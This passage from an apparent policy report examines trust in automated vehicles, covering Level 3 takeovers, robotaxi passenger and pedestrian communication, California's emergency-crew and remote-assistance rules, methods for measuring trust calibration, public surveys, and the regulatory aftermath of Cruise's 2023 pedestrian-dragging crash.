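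Now suppose that one takeover in 10,000 leads to a serious crash. Takeovers would then cause about 10 crashes per 100,000 requests, bringing the total to 11. Level 3 would still be much safer than stopping every time, but nearly all the remaining crashes would involve drivers who had answered the request. If takeovers were as dangerous as automatic stops, the driver would add no safety. The case for Level 3 therefore depends heavily on how well people drive after taking over, which takeover times do not measure.

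According to Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*, Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller attributed the pause to limited customer benefit and high development costs. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also mentions changes among suppliers. None of these reasons suggests that drivers were failing to take over. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still working on Level 3, with a system for speeds up to 81 mph (about 130 km/h), and on a Level 4 car. In early 2026, Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* also listed Tesla, BMW, Ford and GM among the companies refining or developing Level 3.

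The pause is therefore weak evidence that Level 3 is unsafe, but it points to a commercial problem. The limits that make handovers manageable also leave drivers few chances to use the system. A version that works at higher speeds would be more useful, but the car would travel more than twice as far during a 10-second takeover request as it does at 60 kilometres per hour.

Whether skipping Level 3 improves safety also depends on what people drive instead. *Trust in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2025), a systematic literature review, describes Level 3 as a transitional stage. Waiting for Level 4 would avoid urgent handovers, but Mercedes has for now replaced Drive Pilot with a system that drivers must supervise constantly, which people do badly. Level 3 looks defensible in slow motorway traffic if the car can stop safely by itself. Before allowing it at 130 kilometres per hour, regulators should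 ask for evidence from real roads of how well drivers, including the slowest, take over and of what happens when the driver does not respond.

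## Informing passengers, pedestrians and emergency crews

Nobody on board a driverless taxi can take over the driving, so people who are told about a problem can only decide how to respond. A passenger can turn down the ride, ask to get out or call for help. A pedestrian can cross or wait, and a fire crew can move the car or find a way past it.

### What a passenger can learn and do

A robotaxi's screen usually shows the route, the arrival time and a simple picture of the road users the car has detected. Spoken messages remind passengers to fasten their seat belts and announce the end of the trip. In a Waymo, the passenger can also ask the car to pull over, or call the company's support staff.

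Passengers could easily mistake a pull-over request for an emergency brake. The car first has to find somewhere safe to stop, and if that takes 20 seconds at 45 miles per hour, it travels about 400 metres. The request is useful to a passenger who feels ill or thinks the car is going the wrong way, but it is too slow for one who has just seen a lorry blocking the road.

In California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, "remote operations support" covers customer service and dispatching as well as advising the car, so the person who answers a passenger's support call may have no influence over the driving. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers cars in commercial service, requires a two-way link through which staff can support passengers if a failure endangers them. It also requires a visual indicator in the cabin that shows when the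 automation is on, but this does not help passengers who cannot see it.

Passengers most need information when something unexpected happens. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. After a sudden stop, the passenger has to decide whether to stay in the car. "We are experiencing a delay, thank you for your patience" does not help her decide, and she may step out into traffic. A better message would be, "The road ahead is closed. Please stay in the car, because traffic is passing on the left. The car is looking for another route." If the software cannot determine why the car stopped, the message should state that the cause is unknown, since a made-up reason could persuade her to stay in a car she ought to leave.

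### Riders who cannot see the screen

Driverless taxis could make the biggest difference to people who cannot drive, including blind people, many of whom get little or no information from a screen. For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision people, in six groups, for a ride in a people carrier. A human driver stood in for the automation and never spoke to them. The groups discussed their needs for about 50 minutes on the road, then again in a laboratory.

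Many participants began with what they called "blind faith". They already relied on taxi drivers and support workers they could not see to keep them safe, so a car without a driver seemed less strange to them than it might to a sighted person. This faith came from necessity and did not help them tell a good driverless car from a bad one. Ma and colleagues argue that it may also be fragile. A passenger can blame a bad taxi ride on that one driver, but an unexplained swerve may make her distrust driverless cars in general.

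After hard braking, participants wanted to be able to ask what had happened. They also wanted a say in detours. They did not want constant commentary, and one man said that hearing about a bicycle he could do nothing about was almost like being mocked. Participants also handled objects, such as a vibrating box and a heat pad, that illustrated six kinds of touch feedback, but they still preferred voice most often.

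Participants felt most vulnerable at the start and end of the ride. An electric car makes no sound once it has stopped, and one man complained that when a robotaxi honks, the sound stops just as he has worked out where it is coming from. A door that opens automatically can hit someone who expects it to be closed. At the destination, a passenger needs to know whether the car has stopped at the path to the front door or across the driveway, and whether there is a pole beside the car door.

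In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) tested how much information a car should give its passengers. In an online study, 35 people, 12 of them visually impaired, watched three roughly six-minute videos of the same simulated ride. The first gave only safety-related sounds. The second added what the car was doing and how the journey was going, and the third added landmarks and a description of the surroundings at the destination.

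| Information | Average trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 3.10 |
| Safety, driving and route | 3.97 |
| All of these, plus landmarks and destination | 3.94 |

Trust rose with the second version but no further after that. Visually impaired participants also found the third version less practical than the second. These averages combine sighted and visually impaired people, and only three participants described themselves as blind. The simulated car drove equally well in every video, so the study cannot show whether the information improved calibration.

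The comparison also put landmarks and the surroundings at the destination into the same version, even though a statue is entertainment and a pole beside the door is a hazard. One blind participant specifically praised the description of the destination. A sensible design would announce hazards around the door automatically and describe statues only on request.

More announcements can also make silence alarming. One sighted participant in the video study said they felt more anxious hearing the car announce pedestrians, because a missing sound might mean that the car had not detected someone. Passengers cannot brake, so they can't act on this worry.

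Colley and colleagues rule out displays of uncertainty for disabled passengers on similar grounds, because these passengers cannot take control. This reasoning is right for displays of the car's second-by-second confidence in its driving. But if the car warns a passenger before the trip that heavy rain may force it to stop short of her destination, she can choose another way to get there.

### Telling pedestrians that the car will stop

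Pedestrians often look at the driver's face to judge whether a car will wait. Designers have tried to replace that cue with external displays, such as a light band that pulses while the car is giving way, a written message or a walking figure. Some displays describe what the car is doing, while others tell pedestrians to cross, which is riskier because the car controls only its own movements and a human driver may be overtaking in the next lane.

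#### When the display is wrong

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer et al., 2019) tested 18 people in virtual reality and exposed one group to faulty external displays. Participants trusted the displays highly from the start. A wrong signal sharply reduced their trust and sense of safety, but both soon recovered, and their crossing behaviour followed the same pattern. The sample is very small, but the quick recovery is worrying because a display that has failed once may well fail again.

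In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment in a simulator that projects a street around the participant. Sixty people each faced 50 approaching cars. Some cars gave way, beginning to brake 33 or 43 metres away, and others drove on. In some of the trials where the car gave way, a display lit up. It came on one second before braking began in half the design and one second after in the other half. In two trials the display lit up but the car did not stop.

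The first time this happened, 35% of participants walked onto the road. With 60 people, the true share could plausibly be from about 24% to 48%. The timing of the display did not significantly affect this share, although people who normally saw it before the braking began did cross earlier. After a failure, participants reported much higher risk and lower trust.

Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, so people may step out more readily there than on a real street. But a resident who has seen thousands of correct signals may rely on them more than someone who has seen a few dozen. Even rare errors could cause trouble across a large fleet. If the displays lit up for pedestrians a million times a day and were wrong once in a million, one person a day would see a false signal. If 35% of those people stepped out, about 128 people a year would walk in front of a car that was not giving way.

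#### Later findings, and plain braking

The 2024 editorial *Trust in automated vehicles* summarises two later studies that found benefits. In one, displays increased pedestrians' trust and their willingness to cross, and displays with human-like features led to safer crossing than conventional road signals. In the other, well-designed displays helped older people judge whether a car was giving way, so that their safety judgements came close to those of younger participants. The editorial does not report any test of wrong signals, which matters because greater willingness to cross is a benefit only when the car is going to stop.

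| Signal | What the pedestrian learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early, obvious braking | The car is slowing down | Hard to see at first, and the car may be slowing for something else |
| Standard marker lamp | Software is driving | No information about whether the car will stop |
| Yielding display | The car intends to stop | May light up when the car is not stopping |

Braking is the most dependable signal to a pedestrian because it is also what keeps her safe, but it takes time to recognise. A car that brakes gently from 25 miles per hour, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 31 metres and 5.6 seconds to stop. After the first second it is still travelling at more than 20 miles per hour, and someone with poor eyesight may not notice the difference. Braking earlier and a little harder at the start would make it clearer that the car is stopping, without the need for a display.

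A standard marker lamp is safer than a yielding display because it does not signal anyone to cross. A pedestrian who saw the lamp could know not to look for a driver's nod, and a police officer could know that software is in control. California's rules for emergency crews already allow for such lamps, and companies whose cars have them must explain them to crews. But if every company chose its own colour or pattern, pedestrians would have to learn each one.

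Companies that want a yielding display should connect it to measured wheel speed, so that it cannot light up until the car is slowing. This would have prevented the failure in the 2022 experiment, in which the car drove on with the display lit. But it would remove most of the time the display saves, and it would not help if the car braked and then set off again. For a fast-moving car, braking without a display therefore looks like the better choice. A display is easier to justify once the car has stopped, when it could reassure an older person that the car is waiting for her.

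### The blocked ambulance in Austin

Emergency crews have less time than pedestrians to work out what a driverless car is doing, and they may need it to do something unusual. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a shooting in Austin, Texas, killed three people and injured 15, by the FBI's count. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports that a driverless Waymo car on Nueces Street blocked an ambulance heading to the scene. The ambulance had to take another route. A police officer then took manual control of the car and parked it in a garage.

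Between 2:10 and 2:30, firefighters reported up to five more Waymos obstructing the emergency corridor around Guadalupe and West 6th streets. A human taxi driver might also have got in the way, but the crew could have shouted at him to reverse. With an empty car, they had to find out whom to call or how to move it themselves, which took time away from helping the injured.

Although this account does not show that the delay changed what happened to a patient, it does show why crews need to know in advance what an empty car will do when they arrive and how to override it. An officer who wrongly expects the car to notice her gestures may lose time waiting for it to respond.

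### What California requires for emergency crews

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, California has required companies to meet specific duties towards emergency crews since 1 July 2026. The table follows the regulation's text for driverless cars in commercial service that weigh less than 10,001 pounds.

| The company must | Time allowed | What the duty does not guarantee |
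|---|---|---|
| Answer a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials | 30 seconds | That the car will move soon afterwards |
| Connect a crew beside the car to remote staff through a voice device | 30 seconds | That staff can solve the problem |
| Have staff who can immobilise the car, make it move as an official directs or let the official move it | None stated | That the crew knows which option will work |
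| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after an official's message | 2 minutes | That the area will be clear by then |
| Give officials what they need to send such messages | 30 business days after they give notice | That a city which has given no notice can send one tonight |

The two-minute rule requires the company only to issue the instruction to leave the area within two minutes. Centrum.cz misreads it as a duty to get the cars out in that time. FindLaw, which reproduces the statute behind the regulation, gives the same wording as the regulation. If a car is 500 metres inside the zone and averages 10 miles per hour, it needs nearly two more minutes to leave. The area might therefore not be clear until almost four minutes after the official's message, even if no car gets stuck.

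The instruction is still enforceable. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars inside the zone must leave and others must stay out, and the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit if they do not. But the statute does not require the company to tell the official when the last car has left. A dispatcher who assumes the streets are clear after two minutes would be trusting the system too much. Companies could prevent this by sending a count of the cars still inside.

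California's rules do not apply in Texas, but applying them to the Austin timeline shows roughly what they could achieve. The ambulance was delayed by about two minutes, according to the estimate in an earlier section. If the crew had called at once and staff had answered after 30 seconds, they would have had about a minute and a half left to identify the car, explain the problem and move it. Taking another route might still have been quicker. An instruction to avoid the area would probably have helped more with the other cars. If an official had sent that instruction at 2:10, Waymo would have had to direct its fleet by 2:12, well before the reports ended at 2:30.

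The requirement for a voice device could face a legal challenge. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, suggests that federal vehicle regulation may override this requirement and the one for the cabin indicator. If a court agreed, crews could still use the telephone line, but they would have to find the number first.

Companies must also publish a plan for emergency crews. It has to explain:

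- how to recognise the car, approach it safely and tell whether the automation is on;
- how to find out whether anyone is inside and help them to get out;
- how to cut the power, and where crews can safely cut into the body;
- how to move or tow the car.

If a car has an override system that lets someone on the spot move it, the statute requires the company to give police and firefighters access to the system and train them to use it. The training matters more than the written plan, because crews are unlikely to stop and read a plan while a car is blocking an ambulance. Companies have to review the plan every year, but crews who deal with several companies may still have to remember a different procedure for each. A common way of switching every car to manual control would be easier to learn.

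### How remote assistance works

Most of these duties depend on staff who may be many miles from the car. California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate the car in real time, from remote assistants, who do not drive it but can give it information, advice or a new task, or tell it to stop safely. Waymo describes its remote staff as assistants. According to Centrum.cz, they have no joystick and supply context and suggestions while the software keeps control of the driving.

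Suppose a Waymo meets a street with a cone in the middle and cannot tell whether the road is closed.

1. The software recognises that it cannot settle the question, slows down or stops, and sends a request for help.
2. The company passes the request to an assistant who has trained for that kind of problem.
3. The assistant looks at what the car is sending, such as video, its speed and its position.
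4. She answers a question about the scene or suggests a different route.
5. The software uses the answer to plan its next move and carries on driving.

If the software misreads a scene and does not detect the error, it will not request help, and no remote assistant will correct it. The assistant's answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus, requested help, and then drove past the bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

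Remote assistance works best for a car that has already stopped. At 25 miles per hour a car travels about 112 metres in 10 seconds, so an assistant who takes 10 seconds to answer cannot help it avoid a hazard 50 metres ahead. Passengers may assume that someone is watching their trip and will step in. California requires companies to monitor the status of each driverless car continuously, but monitoring status, such as whether a car has lost its connection, does not mean that a person is watching the road.

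The assistant can do more than give advice. Under California's rules, she must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop in its path and make it move as an emergency official directs. She needs a valid driving licence, training and certification for each type of request she handles. A remote driver also needs a permit from the department and must meet stricter conditions on his driving record.

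The rules for assistants do not set a minimum number of staff per car, but the company has to explain to the department how it decides how many it needs. An average night can be a poor guide. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 asked for help once every two hours, and each request took a minute, about eight assistants would be busy at any time and a team of 20 would cope easily. If a power cut made each car ask every 10 minutes, the same fleet would need about 100 assistants. Emergency crews are likely to call during such an event, so a company should keep separate staff for them.

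The public learns much less about remote assistance than the regulator does. The published plan for emergency crews must describe what remote staff do and when they are available. The safety case description sent to the department must cover more, including what prompts a request, how quickly staff respond, what the car sends them, and the average and longest connection delays. The plan does not have to give these figures, or state how often cars send requests or how often staff give a wrong answer. Without this information, a passenger cannot tell how much her trip is likely to depend on remote assistance.

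## Measuring whether people's trust matches the vehicle

A company that improves its warnings, displays and training still needs to check whether people rely on its cars at the right moments. To do this, it has to compare what people do with what the car can do in the same situation. Even a well-designed trust questionnaire covers only the person, so it cannot show on its own whether their trust matches the car's abilities.

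### Why a trust score is not enough

Suppose that a car can handle 90 of 100 situations. The table shows when an invented driver relies on it.

| | Car can handle it | Car cannot handle it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver relies on the car | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| Driver does not rely on it | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Her decision is right in 85 + 4 = 89 situations, or 89% of the time, even though she relies on the car in 6 of the 10 situations where doing so is dangerous because the car cannot handle them. Her over-reliance rate is therefore 60%. She fails to rely on the car in 5 of the 90 situations it can handle, so her under-reliance rate is about 6%.

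If a car can handle 90 of 100 situations, a driver who relies on it in all 100 will be right 90% of the time. That is one point higher than the score of a driver who relies on it selectively and is right 89% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore gives blind reliance a high score when the car is usually capable, and that score rises as the car improves. Researchers should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

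An average trust rating does not show whether drivers rely on the car in the right situations. Suppose a car can handle 90 of 100 situations. One driver relies on it in exactly those 90, while another relies on it in 91, including 6 that it cannot handle. Both might rate their trust at 9 out of 10, although the first driver's reliance falls from 100% to zero when the car cannot cope and the second's falls only from 94% to 60%.

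*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that judging the balance between trust and capability gives more insight into how and why people use automation than measuring that balance objectively. In one of its examples, a driver is well calibrated because she expects a request to take over and prepares for it. But an observer needs to know the car's limits to judge this, because if a request was unlikely, the driver was being needlessly wary.

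The paper is more convincing when it asks researchers to describe what they count as a situation, because that choice changes the result. If the driver relied on the car in six dangerous situations, but five of them were stretches of the same wet road, a researcher who counted that road once would find over-reliance in 2 of 6 dangerous situations, or 33%.

### Too few dangerous cases

Ten dangerous situations are too few to estimate over-reliance well. The driver relied on the car in 6 of them. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for how often she relies on the car in situations it cannot handle would run from 26% to 88%. The interval for her overall accuracy, which is less important, is much narrower, from 81% to 94%.

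Estimating a 60% rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 dangerous situations. If one situation in ten is dangerous, researchers need to observe about 920 situations in total, and they would need far more on real roads, where the dangerous share is much smaller. Simulator studies can stage failures, but if 30 volunteers each meet one and 18 miss it, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate still runs from 41% to 77%.

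Recruiting more people works better than staging more failures for each volunteer, because one person's responses tend to be similar and, after one failure, a person expects another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new display cuts over-reliance from 60% to 40%, a company needs about 97 people per display, with each person facing one dangerous situation.

### What the instruments capture

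| Instrument | What it captures | How it misleads | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The person's attitude | Answers can reflect comfort or a general liking for technology | To compare introductions or follow one group over time |
| Gaze | Whether the driver is watching the road | She can watch without expecting to act, and at Level 3 she may look away | To study supervision at Level 2 |
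| Interventions | When the driver overrules the car | She may only want to go faster, and an alert driver and a sleeping one look alike until the car errs | When researchers know what the car would have done |
| Use in unsuitable conditions | Reliance outside the operating domain | She may be watching very closely, or may not know the limit | To study whole fleets from their logs |
| Physiological signals | Arousal from moment to moment | Something other than the car may have caused it | Alongside another measure, to find moments worth examining |

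The best-known questionnaire is Jian and colleagues' scale from 2000. It has 12 statements, some negative, and treats distrust as the low end of trust. Other researchers consider distrust a separate dimension, since answers to the negative statements often form their own cluster. *Trust in automated vehicles* leans towards a single dimension, because that cluster may only reflect how people respond to negative wording. It advises researchers to keep a validated scale's wording, repeat the measurement, and use a single question only when there is no alternative.

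Later questionnaires break trust into parts, such as the system's reliability, its predictability and its developers' intentions. Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025), in *TRUCE-AV*, gave people such a questionnaire before and after two automated drives in a simulator. Participants' average score for familiarity with similar systems fell from 2.46 to 2.14 out of 5, although they had just gained experience. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the drives changed what people understood by a "similar system". A score can therefore change because people interpret the question differently.

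The same study shows that trust is hard to separate from comfort. Participants' ratings of trust and discomfort in the second drive had a correlation of −0.97, so the two ratings contained almost the same information. A smooth ride could raise such a trust rating without making the car any safer.

Questionnaires still predict some behaviour. *Trust in automated vehicles* cites a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between reported trust and how often drivers checked on the automation. But researchers can't tell from a driver's answers or gaze whether she checks less often because she overtrusts a poor car or because she correctly trusts a good one.

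Use in unsuitable conditions is the most promising measure for carmakers because it partly compares drivers' reliance with what the car can do. For example, if the manual advises against lane centring in heavy rain, but logs show that owners use it for 40% of their motorway miles in dry weather and 38% in heavy rain, they are barely adjusting their reliance to the car's limits. Logs from thousands of cars would include enough rainy miles for a precise estimate, but the company would need gaze data to know whether those drivers were supervising closely.

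Physiological signals are the hardest to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues' second drive included a funny podcast and a sad one. If a camera had detected a smile or a frown at those moments, it would have measured the driver's reaction to the podcast rather than their trust in the vehicle.

### Estimating trust while the car drives

A driver can't fill in a questionnaire every minute, so engineers are trying to estimate her trust automatically. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, use a simple model with three changing quantities: trust, perceived risk and mental workload. Each is updated every second by the same kind of equation. For trust it is

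*T*(next) = *aT*(now) + *bd* + *c*

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The constant *a* sets how slowly trust changes, *b* is the effect of the construction zone, and *c* is a steady drift. Each driver has her own thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload. The model predicts that she will use the automation if her trust is above its threshold, her perceived risk is below its threshold, or her workload is above its threshold.

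In an example with invented values of *a* = 0.98, *b* = −0.01 and *c* = 0.014, a driver's trust is steady at 0.70 on an ordinary street. One second into a construction zone, her trust is 0.98 × 0.70 − 0.01 + 0.014 = 0.69. If her threshold is 0.60, her trust drops below it after 12 seconds. The model then predicts that she will switch the automation off, unless she sees little risk or has a high workload.

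Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to each of 16 people aged 19 to 31, using several minutes of each person's drive in a simulator. The inputs were the construction zones, when the person switched the automation on or off, and the ratings they gave while the simulator paused at junctions. The model matched reliance in more than 80% of the seconds for 13 people and all three ratings closely for nine.

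Those figures describe data that the model had already been fitted to. For the seven people it fitted well on both counts, Jeevanandam and Jain refitted it to the first half of the drive and tested it on the second half. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them, but 67%, 41% and 36% for the other three. In the best case, the model correctly predicted all three times that one driver took over in the second half.

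Accuracy per second also has the same weakness as the 89% in the earlier example. For two of the 16 people, no threshold was crossed, so the model predicted no change. They made none, and the model scored 100%. A rule that always predicts no change would also have scored 100% for them.

Bhalla and colleagues use sensors instead. Their 31 participants, aged 18 to 66, experienced two automated drives of 11 to 12 minutes and rated their trust from 1 to 10 a total of 17 times, after particular events. A camera recorded gaze direction and estimated seven facial emotions, while a wearable device recorded heart rate. The best of ten machine-learning models was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It predicted the trust rating correctly 94% of the time. Facial emotion contributed most to its predictions and heart rate least.

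That 94% probably overstates how well the model would work on a new driver. Bhalla and colleagues cut the recordings into 10-second windows that began a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows shared 99% of their time span. They estimated trust between ratings by drawing a straight line from one rating to the next, which turned at most 527 ratings into more than 400,000 labelled windows. They tested the models by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the data, but do not report keeping all of a person's data on the same side of each split. If windows from the same moment were in both the training and the test data, the model could succeed by recognising the moment or the person. Another reason for doubt is that the same signals explained at most 17% of the variation in comfort, even though comfort and trust moved closely together.

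Neither project can measure calibration. The automation in Jeevanandam and Jain's study never failed, so the car could have handled every situation in which a participant switched it off. Bhalla and colleagues predicted trust ratings but did not test whether those ratings matched the car's abilities.

### Should cars adapt to these estimates?

Both papers propose cars that respond to the driver's estimated trust, though neither tested one. Jeevanandam and Jain imagine a driver who trusts the car far more than using it requires. They suggest warning her earlier before she has to take control, because drivers who trust the car too much tend to take over badly.

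However, a car that can detect a problem early enough to give one driver 15 seconds can give everyone 15 seconds. Personal timing would spare the other drivers only a few seconds of driving and would be dangerous if the estimate of a driver's trust were wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drivers trust the car far too much, and the software flags 80 of them along with 180 of the other 900. Only 31% of the flagged drivers are overtrusting, which matters little if a flag just brings an earlier warning. But the 20 overtrusting drivers it misses would be at risk if the car gave unflagged drivers less time than before, so a car should use such estimates only to add protection.

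The estimate is also useless when the car's software misses a hazard, because the software will then classify a trusting driver as correctly calibrated.

Adaptation would be most useful for drivers who watch the road but do not expect to act, because an ordinary gaze alarm does not detect them. To show that adaptation helps, researchers would have to randomly assign drivers to an adaptive or an ordinary car, stage a failure, and count how many in each group respond in time. They would also need drivers' consent to the monitoring. In a study by Bhalla and colleagues, volunteers rated their acceptance of a car that processes their emotions at only 3.24 out of 5.

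### Surveys of the public

Surveys reach far more people than experiments do, but they measure attitudes to driverless cars in general. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) and Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* cover how comfortable people are with the cars. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports a poll on trust by AAA, the American motoring organisation. J.D. Power (2024), a market research company, measured confidence, and Smart Cities Dive gives the sample for that study.

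| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | All | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all | 40% extremely or very comfortable | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, February and March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | Comfort riding alone in an autonomous vehicle | 25% somewhat or very comfortable | 72% | 21% |
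| AAA, January 2025 | 888 US adults | Trust in, or fear of, riding in a self-driving vehicle | 13% trust, 26% unsure, 61% afraid | – | – |
| J.D. Power, 2024 | 733 people in five robotaxi cities and 3,000 nationally | Confidence riding in a fully automated vehicle | – | 76% | 20% |

The two surveys from 2026 found similar shares of adults at least somewhat comfortable, 23% in Pew's and 25% in Batur and Pendyala's. Other questions give different impressions. In a separate analysis of Pew panel data, KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that 62% probably or definitely would not want to ride. Not wanting a ride is different from feeling uncomfortable in one, so this figure does not show that discomfort has risen. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a road safety campaign group, reports in *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support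 for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that 81% were concerned about sharing the road with these vehicles.

AAA has the longest-running trend data. It found 78% of people afraid to ride in a self-driving car in 2017, according to Fortune (2017). Fear later fell, but then jumped from 55% to 68% in one year, as CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports. It fell from 66% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The 2025 poll has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so if the 2024 sample was similar, chance could explain this drop. Trust rose from 9% to 13% over the same year, a change barely too large to attribute to chance, but was still below its 2022 level of 15%.

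#### Does riding change people's minds?

Riders are much more comfortable with autonomous vehicles than non-riders, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over, and that riders tended to have more education and income. People who already like the idea of autonomous vehicles are also more likely to book a ride.

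This selection could in principle explain the whole gap. Batur and Pendyala's figures could arise without riding changing anyone's mind, provided comfortable people were about eight times as likely as others to have taken a ride (roughly 20% against 3%). That is plausible, since few people pay for a trip that frightens them.

In a 2026 survey by Cox Automotive, 83% of riders said they had a better opinion of autonomous vehicles after riding, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). In the first edition of its robotaxi study, J.D. Power found that 47% gained trust during a ride. These answers suggest a real effect, although people may misremember what they thought before. Cox's sample may also be unusual, because 18% had used a robotaxi, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have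 concerns*, compared with 5% in Pew's survey. Offering free rides to randomly chosen people, and surveying them alongside people who received no offer, would be a much better test of whether riding changes trust.

#### Why acceptance is not calibration

Acceptance is willingness to use or live alongside a vehicle. People can have good reasons to refuse a vehicle they consider safe, such as job losses, which about 85% of the people in the KPBS report expected driverless cars to cause. Different signs of acceptance can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while more of them considered using it.

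A population can also overtrust one kind of car while undertrusting another. In a year when AAA found growing fear of self-driving vehicles, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*.

Greater acceptance may also endanger people outside the car. Riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey were about three times as likely as non-riders to say they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries gives some support for that confidence in driverless cars, but not in a Tesla with a distracted supervisor, and a pedestrian may not be able to tell the two apart.

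Surveys would measure calibration better if they described situations in which engineers know what the car can do. For example, a researcher could ask people whether they would step out in front of a driverless taxi travelling at 25 miles per hour if it were 10 metres away, which is too close for it to stop, and whether they would do so if it were 40 metres away. Anyone who would step out at both distances is trusting the car to stop faster than it can.

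## Responding to failures and deciding when trust may be restored

When a driverless car fails, people should usually trust it less, at least in the situation where it failed. To judge how much less, and for how long, they depend on the company to respond in roughly this order:

1. **Report.** Tell the regulator promptly that something went wrong.
2. **Disclose fully.** Hand over the video and data, and point out the worst part.
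3. **Restrict.** Stop driving wherever the failure could happen again, even before anyone knows the cause.
4. **Correct.** Find the cause and change the software, the maps or the staff's procedures.
5. **Prove the correction.** Show that the changed car handles the hazard that defeated the old one.
6. **Return in stages.** Resume on a small scale, with an agreed point at which to stop again.

Cruise failed at disclosure in 2023. Waymo restricted and corrected its cars in 2026, but some of the corrections did not hold.

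### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives a company five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, or an airbag went off. This applies to both driver assistance and driverless cars, if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. For cars at Level 3 and above, companies must also report lesser crashes monthly if they probably caused more than $1,000 of damage.

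The order covers only crashes, so NHTSA may learn that a car sped past road workers only through a complaint, its own questions or a recall. A robotaxi recall is usually a formal defect notice followed by a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. The company must file the notice within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, but it often has some freedom over when to decide. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo safety committee first met on 20 April 2026 to discuss cars entering closed freeways, and the company decided on a recall seven weeks later.

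California has partly closed this gap. New rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). An officer who sees a driverless car run a red light issues a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice is mainly a report to the regulator, not a fine. It creates a record of violations that caused no crash, but only when an officer sees them.

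The rules also let the DMV impose targeted restrictions, such as barring a fleet from one kind of road. A regulator that can only suspend a whole permit must either let cars with a known fault keep driving or halt a service that may be safer than human drivers everywhere else.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

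Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The DMV said they showed it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video ten days later. Cruise maintained that it had shown everything. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but that poor internet connections may have interrupted it. Nobody described the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm did not find that staff had set out to mislead anyone. But connection problems cannot explain why Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

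On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, recalled 950 cars in November, and was penalized in 2024.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
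| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

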